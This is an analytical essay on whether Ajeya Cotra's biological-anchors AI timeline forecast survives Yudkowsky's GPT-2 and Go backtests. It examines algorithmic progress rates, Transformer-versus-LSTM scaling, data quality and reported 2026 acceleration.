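Her definition makes the claim almost impossible to test, since nobody can rerun a research project from 2006 with unlimited money. It also fits her evidence badly, because Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks more or less as published, without giving researchers a few years to improve them.

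### A rate from old milestones, applied to a new one

All of Cotra's evidence concerns how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result fell. Besides the 16-month halving time for matching AlexNet's performance, she cites commercial optimisation software. On the same hardware, the time it took to solve a standard set of problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. She also cites Paul Christiano, who thought the results of Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

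The chess engines showed that rates like these are little evidence of how much compute an old method needs to reach a new result. A defender of Cotra could therefore deny that the rates imply Yudkowsky's multipliers.

This works as a defence of the measurements, but not of the forecast. Cotra estimated how much compute transformative AI would take with the methods of 2020, and then reduced it for each later year Y:

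C(Y) = C(2020) / 2^((Y − 2020)/H),

where H is the halving time. No system of 2020 was close to being transformative. The ratio C(2020)/C(Y) therefore compares an old method with a new one at a level that the old method had not reached. It is a matching multiplier at a new milestone, exactly what Yudkowsky asked about for GPT-2 and AlphaGo. Cotra had already made the leap from old milestones to new ones, and his backtest checks whether it works.

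If multipliers at new milestones are larger, compute requirements fall faster than Cotra assumed and transformative AI arrives sooner. Astral Codex Ten cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy targets, such as AlexNet's accuracy, and hard ones. Cotra had a sensible reason to assume a slower rate than the measured one, but the difficulty of the target seems to have mattered more, and it is a reason to assume a faster rate.

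A halving time may reflect the choice of baseline rather than the progress of the field. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token. The models share one design, but each uses more compute than the last. Measured against an LSTM, the series becomes about 63% more efficient every year, which is a halving time of 17 months. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, it is always about twice as efficient, so its rate of progress is zero. The series appears to improve against the LSTM only because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows.

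Cotra treated better algorithms and bigger compute budgets as separate factors and multiplied them. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from growing budgets and would slow if they stopped growing.

### How far the predictions miss

The Go case strongly supports Yudkowsky. Even by the lowest estimate, a program from 2006 would need about 1,500 times the distributed AlphaGo's compute to match it, which is nearly a hundred times the top of his range.

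His GPT-2 case is weaker, because the estimate of 760 is for a one-layer LSTM, and a deeper recurrent network from early 2017 might need far less.

Yudkowsky's cut-off falls just before the Transformer, and moving it a few months later in 2017 would also change the answer. The older method would then be a 2017-style Transformer, which needs about 1.9 times the compute of a modern Transformer at GPT-2's budget, according to the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. GPT-2's own design lies between the two, so the multiplier for matching it would be between 1 and 1.9. Under Cotra's assumption, it would be about 1.7, which is within that range, so the assumption would pass the test.

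Moving the cut-off from before the Transformer to after it could therefore reduce the multiplier from hundreds to less than two. Architectures improved in one large step during this period, which a steady halving time describes poorly. Yudkowsky chose periods that were unfavorable to Cotra, but a forecast that runs for decades has to account for periods like these.

### The same predictions at faster rates

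Cotra's only mistake may have been choosing too slow a rate of progress. Researchers have since published several faster rates for language models. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct an efficiency gain of about 2.1 times a year over the same period, or a halving every 11 months. They also cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that the 8-month figure is too fast, partly because measured efficiency correlates with the amount of compute. Correcting for this might cut the total gain by a factor of ten, leaving progress of roughly twofold a year. Astral Codex Ten gives Epoch AI's figure as threefold a year.

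The table shows what each rate predicts for the two tests.

| Rate of progress | GPT-2 multiplier (2 years) | Go multiplier (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 1.7 | 16 |
| Halving every 16 months (AlexNet) | 2.8 | 180 |
| 2.1 times a year | 4.4 | 1,700 |
| Halving every 8 months | 8 | 33,000 |
| 3 times a year | 9 | 59,000 |

Counting only the nine years to the Fan Hui match would lower the Go figures by at most a factor of 3. We can also reverse the calculation and work out halving times from the estimated multipliers.

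| Estimate | Multiplier | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: the qLSTM's result at small scale | 1.9 | 26 months |
| GPT-2: average over published language models | 8.4 | 8 months |
| GPT-2: plain LSTM, extrapolated | 760 | 2.5 months |
| Go: 100 points per doubling, against distributed AlphaGo | 1,500 | 11 months |
| Go: 100 points per doubling, against one-machine AlphaGo | 34,000 | 8 months |
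| Go: 50 points per doubling, against distributed AlphaGo | 40 billion | 3.4 months |
| Go: gains that die out before Fan Hui's level | None | None |

The apparent fit of an 8-month halving time to both cases is mostly luck. The GPT-2 figure of 8.4 comes from the same collection of models as the 8-month rate, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The Go figure of 34,000 is based on the smaller AlphaGo and on the assumption that the gain per doubling never shrinks.

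Other pairs of estimates don't fit any common rate. If the plain LSTM needs 760 times GPT-2's compute, the halving time is 2.5 months. Ten years at that rate would give a Go multiplier of about 300 trillion. A rate near 3 months could still fit if the pessimistic Go estimate is right. With ranges this wide, someone looking back can find a rate to suit almost any view, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about explaining the past with trends.

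There is little reason to expect a single rate to fit both tests. The formula's only variable is the number of years, but the multiplier depends on how the older method improves with compute and how much it must improve to match the newer system. The GPT-2 and Go tests differ in both respects. If tree search cannot reach professional level with any amount of compute, no rate can fit the Go case.

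### Karnofsky's defence of the forecast as an upper bound

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, responded later that month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argues that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targets assumptions Cotra didn't make, in particular that transformative AI will come from the deep learning of 2020. He doesn't discuss the GPT-2 or Go tests.

Cotra had written that her calculation follows one expensive route among many. By the time anyone can afford that route, someone may already have taken it or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky therefore reads her dates as a soft upper bound, meaning that transformative AI should probably arrive by those dates and could come sooner.

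Large multipliers mean that new methods reduce compute requirements faster than Cotra assumed. That brings the date forward, which is consistent with an upper bound. The Go case shows how such a bound would have worked. Suppose a forecaster in 2006 started with a program at GNU Go's level on one processor and knew that each doubling of compute added 100 points. The program would need about 25 doublings to reach Fan Hui's level. A sponsor willing to pay for a thousand processors would provide ten of those doublings. If hardware doubled in power per dollar every 18 months and better algorithms halved the compute needed every 2.5 years, the other 15 would take 14 years, giving a date of 2020. AlphaGo beat Fan in 2015, so the bound would have held. With 50 points per doubling, the date would have been about 2043, and the bound would still have held but been of little use for planning.

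Karnofsky's own quotations from Cotra show a gap in his defence. She thought the method was inherently biased toward late dates but that other distortions offset this, and she preferred to treat the result as "a rough central estimate". The large multipliers count against using the date as a central estimate, even if it is a sound upper bound.

Yudkowsky's own position had a similar difficulty. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy character points out that Eliezer can't easily claim both that the estimate fails as an upper bound and that it is predictably too late. The Eliezer character admits that this objection is partly fair. He then separates two opinions, that the biological estimate tells us very little and that the resulting dates are too late. The backtest mainly supports the second.

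### Kokotajlo's repair

Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky that a halving every 2.5 years was too slow, but he saw this as a reason to adjust the model and keep the framework. He thought 2.5 years was about right for ordinary progress, or even a little fast, but that really important ideas come along perhaps once a decade and raise the average rate of progress. When he used the model, he also replaced Cotra's six biological anchors with his own probabilities for how much compute transformative AI would need.

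Invented numbers can illustrate how this would change the backtest. Suppose ordinary progress halves compute requirements every 2.5 years, and one breakthrough per decade cuts them by another factor of 100. Over ten years, requirements fall by a factor of 16 × 100 = 1,600, equivalent to halving every 11 months. But a two-year period has only about a one-in-five chance of containing the breakthrough. The multiplier for that period would be about 170 with the breakthrough and 1.7 without it. Neither a large multiplier for GPT-2 nor a small one for the two years after it would refute this model.

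The repair makes the forecast less precise, because nobody knows when the next breakthrough will come or how large it will be. Adam Shimi, another commenter, raised a broader objection. He took Yudkowsky's main point to be that nobody can know how much compute AGI will need until they nearly know how to build it. Kokotajlo could replace Cotra's probabilities with his own, but he would still need evidence for them.

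### Kosoy's question about what the numbers mean

Mark Xu had proposed converting FLOP from any later year into 2020 FLOP at a ratio that changes smoothly with time. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asked what "2020-FLOPS-equivalent" could mean if the algorithms of 2020 stop improving, since matching a later algorithm might then take an astronomical amount of compute. Xu could extend the curve of performance against compute from one generation of algorithms to the next, but Kosoy saw no reason for that curve to stay the same. He would also need a scale for measuring how good transformative AI has to be, and general ability has no equivalent of the Elo rating.

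Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods and that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. Kosoy replied that she had asked what the quantity meant, not how large it was.

For example, converting AlphaGo's compute into "2006 FLOP" could multiply it by 1,500 or by 40 billion, or no conversion may exist. The answer depends on how tree search performs far beyond the range anyone has tested. Xu's conversion ratio is how many times more compute an older method needs to match a newer one, so it has a value only if the older method can reach the target.

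Cotra's definition avoids part of the problem because her imaginary team isn't tied to any particular algorithm, so a ceiling on one method doesn't show that the team would fail. According to Kokotajlo, she also gave a 10% chance that no amount of compute, not even 10⁷⁰ FLOP, would be enough with the ideas of 2020. But that probability is a judgement, and we can't tell from either backtest whether it is too high or too low. Given Kosoy's objection, the forecast is still usable for someone who already believes that present methods can reach transformative AI, but it gives a doubter no reason to change their mind.

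### The record since 2020

In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reviewed Cotra's forecast, which gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. He concluded that a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible. Most current estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and by 2022 Cotra had moved her own to 2040.

He traces most of the error to algorithmic progress. Part of his evidence is John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of compute, but their estimate that algorithms would improve 30% a year was far too low. Effective compute, which combines more compute with better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall.

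An error of this size has a large effect on the predicted dates. Alexander describes the forecast as requiring growth of twelve orders of magnitude. That takes 22 years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and 12 years if it is 10.7 times. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

This is good evidence for Kokotajlo's position. The parameter that Yudkowsky attacked was badly wrong, in the direction that large multipliers would suggest, but changing it was enough to make the model agree with current opinion. That agreement doesn't prove the new date is right.

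Yudkowsky had also expected a paradigm change to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander found no such change by early 2026. The closest candidate was the arrival around 2024 of models that use much more compute to reason before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this was worth a tenfold increase in training compute, though it makes each answer more expensive. A tenfold gain would take almost nine years at Cotra's assumed rate, but about two at Epoch AI's. Alexander thought the change was too small to be the kind Yudkowsky had in mind.

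He does credit Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates. Yudkowsky had argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s to produce AI, researchers would find something better first, so AI would arrive earlier either way. So far, deep learning itself has improved faster than Cotra expected.

### The guess that GPT would level off

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also makes a prediction about the design Cotra started from. Yudkowsky suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a human brain and trained with the methods of 2021, would mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. GPT-4 did not yet exist, but he guessed that the scaled-up model would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". If he was right, Cotra's estimate wasn't even an upper bound, because scaling up that design would never produce the AI she was forecasting.

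Karnofsky disagreed at the time. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he accepted that the exact GPT design might not be enough, but thought something close to it was a strong contender.

The guess was wrong as a prediction about what GPT's descendants could do. AI systems are now far more capable than GPT-4. Alexander reports that the scaling laws have mostly held, and that by early 2026 the best systems could complete tasks that take people hours and were approaching those that take a day.

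Nobody has tested the literal version of the forecast, because developers kept changing the design and the training. The later architecture changes are probably not the reason there was no plateau, since they hardly altered the scaling exponent in small models. Yudkowsky had given mixture-of-experts as an example of a technique that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he doubted it would succeed. Developers did adopt it, and Gundlach and colleagues put its gain at about a factor of 2, or one halving on Cotra's schedule. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have contributed more to recent systems, and nobody knows how far the 2020 recipe would have gone without them.

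## How much of the progress is due to architectural ideas

The Transformer's advantage over a plain LSTM grows with compute. If an LSTM needs hundreds of times GPT-2's compute to match it, the multiplier is that large only because OpenAI had a lot of compute to use. At 2012 budgets, the two designs would have been much closer. The difference in 2019 therefore came from both the architecture and the hardware, and there is no neutral way to divide the credit between them.

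### The order of the two changes

The two hypothetical methods from the earlier example perform equally well at 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the old one has a scaling exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.06. Suppose a laboratory starts with the old method at 10¹⁶ FLOP and ends with the new one at 10²¹, which halves its excess loss. The new method's share of that improvement depends on whether the calculation changes the method or the compute first.

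| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to architecture |
|---|---|---|
| More compute, then the new method | 10^0.25, or five sixths | 10^0.05, or one sixth |
| The new method, then more compute | 10^0.30, or all of it | None |

We calculate the shares from logarithms of the loss because successive reductions in loss multiply. In the second order, the new method gets no credit because switching to it at 10¹⁶ FLOP doesn't change the loss. But in either order, the old method would need ten times as much compute to match the final result. Averaging the two orders would give architecture a twelfth of the credit, but this is only a convention. The part of the improvement whose credit depends on the order requires both the new method and the extra compute.

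The Transformer's share of the progress in real language models also depends on when we count the switch from LSTMs. According to Gundlach and colleagues, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, while better algorithms multiplied its effect by about 3,360. Measured in the compute an LSTM would need, the total improvement is about 10.5 orders of magnitude. If we count the switch at the end of the period, when the Transformer saves a factor of 352, it contributes 2.5 orders of magnitude, or 24% of the total. If we count it at the start, when budgets were near 10¹⁵ FLOP and the saving was about sixfold, it contributes 0.8, or 7%. Compute accounts for most of the improvement either way.

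### Hardware as a source of ideas

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued in reply to Yudkowsky that compute has been the main driver of AI progress. In comments that Astral Codex Ten reprints, he points out that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few. More compute improves systems directly, lets researchers run more experiments, and makes compute-heavy methods worth developing. Shulman therefore attributes some improvements in algorithms to better hardware.

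He cites the chess experiments among his evidence. Paul Christiano calculated a 50-fold saving from software for the 1995 championship, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000. Software would therefore account for at most about 36% of the combined saving on a logarithmic scale. Its share would be much larger at the playing strength of 2015, which the old programs could hardly reach.

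Vanessa Kosoy asked whether the search used in classical chess programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable advantage in compute, or whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that followed simple scripted rules, could ever compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu proposed in reply that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range in which adding compute improves it and beyond which returns diminish steeply. In his model, old and new algorithms perform about equally well within the old one's range, and the new one's main advantage is that its range extends much further. As an example, Xu cited the graphs in which Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers.

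Xu credits the new algorithm for using each unit of compute better, but counts the gains from its ability to use more compute mainly as hardware progress. This corresponds to the second order in the invented example, where architecture gets no credit. The opposite choice is also defensible, because if the old algorithm is past its useful range, extra hardware would have achieved little without the new idea.

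Charlie Steiner, another commenter, accepted that programmers adapt software to the hardware they have, but objected that this doesn't limit what better software could do. He argued that advances in software might still change the compute needed for human-level AI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and might be much harder to predict than advances in hardware. Past records can't refute this, because they contain only the ideas that researchers found, but they can't support so large a figure either.

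Shulman's indirect effect is easier to check, and it fits some ideas better than others. It fits DeepMind's Chinchilla rule well, which corrected Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between network size and training text. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it meant paying for many large runs.

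The Transformer is a weaker case because it was already visibly useful at less than a hundredth of GPT-2's compute. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention uses, even appeared before most developers needed it. Josephson notes that researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on models too small for memory to matter much.

Josephson nevertheless expects most large advances to need a lot of compute to find and confirm. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model updated Cotra's forecast, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though researchers run fewer experiments at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more compute than was available a few years earlier.

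Forethought suggests that compute could also help by making the benefit of scale-dependent ideas more obvious as budgets grow. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might then have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. Researchers could hardly have missed an improvement that large, though somebody would still have had to try the idea.

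### Whether working architectures are much alike

One LessWrong commenter gives particular designs even less credit, and thinks that all architectures perform similarly at large enough scale if information and error signals can pass through many layers without fading or exploding. On this view, the Transformer is a well-optimised relative of the recurrent network, and attention is nothing special. The commenter also thinks that far better architectures, with better scaling exponents, exist but are still undiscovered.

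The image results fit this well, since convolutional networks matched vision Transformers when both had modern training and similar compute. The 2025 recurrent networks with billions of parameters also fit. They needed new components to catch up, but many of these were added around the memory cell rather than inside it.

If the commenter is right, much of the improvement that researchers credit to the Transformer comes from parts it shares with other deep networks, such as residual connections and layer normalization. Replacing a one-layer LSTM with a Transformer changes these parts as well as attention, so Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 352 measures the combined effect of all these changes.

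There is also evidence against near-equivalence. In speech, Droppo and Elibol found different scaling exponents for LSTMs and Transformers, even though their LSTMs had some of the Transformer's training aids. Plain networks fell far behind a small convolutional network on ImageNet. Recurrent networks that matched a Transformer's average loss could still be much worse at finding a fact in a document. Two architectures may therefore be nearly equivalent on one task but not on another.

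### A few changes account for most of the measured gain

Gundlach and colleagues divided their total of 3,360 among the innovations they studied. The table gives each innovation's share of the total's logarithm at 2023 compute budgets.

| Change | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's allocation to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% |

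The first two make up the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes. Only the first is architectural, because the second, the Chinchilla rule, changes how developers divide compute but not the network's design.

The finding that two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is less sensitive to assumptions than the total factor of 352. It still held when Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in exponents 25% smaller or larger. If the baseline were a stronger recurrent network that needed only 10 times the Transformer's compute, the total would fall to about 96, but the Transformer's share would still be half because the other changes are small.

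The Transformer's 72% is its share of the progress that the reconstruction explains. Ho and colleagues estimated a total factor of 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers and many small innovations could account for it, or the exponent used for the LSTM could be slightly off. If the missing factor comes from something other than the Transformer, the Transformer's share drops to 59%.

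Mixture-of-experts may also account for more of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues gave it a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain grows with scale. The gain is 7 for 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20 for 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. With a gain of 7, the Transformer's share would be just over 60%.

Combining the gains reported in separate papers would overstate the total because improvements overlap. Two innovations may fix the same weakness, which leaves less for the second to fix. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes in small networks. Multiplied together, those gains come to a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

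Josephson makes the stronger claim that advances that depend on large amounts of compute account for perhaps 99% of all gains so far. His own figures don't support that number on a logarithmic scale. He credits the Transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain and measures a combined 3.5-fold gain from three improvements that work at any size, which would make the Transformer's share about 65% to 76%. That range is also closer than 99% to Gundlach and colleagues' result.

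Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. That is possible, but their data contain only one large architectural transition, which is weak evidence of how often such transitions happen or how large the next will be.

### Progress measured against a fixed reference

The rate of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts series gains 63% a year against an LSTM and nothing against an ordinary Transformer. The 63% figure follows from the multiplier formula, in which the LSTM's disadvantage grows with compute C as C^(b/a − 1), where a is the LSTM's exponent and b the Transformer's. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the fitted exponents imply that this disadvantage grows 59% a year against the older Transformer design and 73% against the newer one, even though neither design changes during the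 year. The published figure lies between these two rates.

The finding of zero progress against the ordinary Transformer rests on the assumption that mixture-of-experts gives the same gain at every level of compute. If Forethought's sources are right that the gain grows with compute, the series would show progress against the ordinary Transformer as well, but that progress would again involve no new ideas.

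Byrnes thinks this effect explains most of the rapid progress that Ho and colleagues found. He imagines that the Transformer was N times as efficient as an LSTM at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had switched in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, Ho and colleagues' method would still show a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the seven years.

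Holding compute fixed shows how much improvement remains without this effect. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of growing compute, doubling about every 7 months, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Roughly half of the apparent progress, on a logarithmic scale, therefore came from growing compute. Most of the other half came from the switch to the Transformer, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

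The LSTM is a sensible baseline for measuring what the Transformer contributed, but a poor one for judging whether researchers are still finding better methods. The measured gain over the LSTM would keep rising with training compute even if research stopped.

### What came after the Transformer

Byrnes treats the Transformer as a very large improvement that grew with scale. He estimates that all later changes to the core learning algorithm, from 2018 to early 2026, added less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. This includes a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for five changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2 for tricks they left out. The last factor is a guess, and Byrnes says he is not an expert in training language models.

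He lists several other kinds of progress separately. Some innovations made long context windows practical, but he has no figure for their value. Better code for particular chips can make training 3 to 20 times faster, depending on how poor the first version was, but these gains are limited because a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time. Training with human feedback and teaching models to reason before they answer don't fit easily into a measure of efficiency.

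Byrnes also warns that the same improvement can be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the larger cluster uses only 40% of its capacity where the smaller one used 60%. Engineers then do the work needed to get it back to 60%. The company could call that a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms and also count all the new chips as growth in compute, but multiplying the two figures would exaggerate the total. He suspects this partly explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put algorithmic progress as high as fourfold a year.

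As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's recent program for training small language models. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, against about $43,000 for the original training run. Byrnes shows how this 600-fold saving could break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
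| Better use of the chips | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 33% |

Only the total of 600 comes from actual costs. He chose four plausible factors that multiply to that total, so the example shows that his account is possible but doesn't confirm it. The example also starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it leaves out the architectural change that matters most in Yudkowsky's test.

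### Better data as a rival explanation

Several writers suspect that people credit algorithms with gains that come from data. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for any progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that most software progress might be due to data quality, and that much of the rest might come from a few scale-dependent changes.

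Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's web pages with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select text that improves models. Patel and Han combined recipes with collections and trained the models with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

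The comparison used OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Losses weren't comparable because a model usually predicts text best when the text resembles its training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and the 2025 recipe by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined reduction.

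The split between data and recipe also depends on which is improved first. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, since adding separate effects for each explains 88% of the variation in test scores. Independent savings in compute would multiply to a factor of about 44. But when they changed both together, efficiency rose by 57% a year, or a factor of only 15 over six years. The recipe adds a factor of 1.25 if the data is improved first, while the data adds about 4 if the recipe is improved first. Data's share of the joint gain therefore ranges from 52% to 92%, which still supports their conclusion that data contributed more.

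This does not conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 72% for the Transformer. Patel and Han hold the basic architecture fixed, because they start with GPT-2, which came out two years after the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same text. Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 for recipes is also in line with Byrnes's estimate of a factor of less than 10 for everything after the Transformer.

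The factor of 12 may not apply to large models. Removing poor text helps a small network a lot because it has little capacity, but a large one can learn from mixed material. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large network trains on the same pages dozens of times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps at small scale but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. The measured gain also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, computer code and scientific papers, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with everyday questions in English.

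Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made much larger amounts of compute usable, by keeping long training runs stable and fitting bigger networks into memory. Xu's view is similar. An experiment with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that contribution, since even GPT-2's recipe works at that size.

### The acceleration of 2026

By 2026 the leading models differed from GPT-2 in far more than architecture. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed this to reasoning models. These models improve mainly through further training after they have learned to predict text, and through the compute they use to answer.

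Pretraining loss is more relevant to Yudkowsky's GPT-2 test. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a later model that began producing major results in mathematics. The company's graph shows the decline accelerating steeply in 2026.

A better architecture could make loss fall faster, but these figures can't show that it did. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, so a model with the same design would reach a lower loss if it were trained on more or better code. The published losses also don't come with each model's training compute, so nobody can tell whether an improvement came from a more efficient method or from more compute. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller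 part to automation, but doesn't say how much of the research contribution came from architecture, data or training methods.

The slow years are just as hard to interpret. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. But if a company uses a more efficient design to build a cheaper model with the same loss, a graph of loss shows no progress. Mowshowitz also reports worries that a change of tokenizer affected the early figures and that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts the second.

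METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. That explanation concerns who or what finds the improvements, which could be better architectures, better data or faster code. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He added that Anthropic had deliberately withheld details of what was driving the speedup because it considered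 them commercially sensitive and feared that others would use them to go faster.
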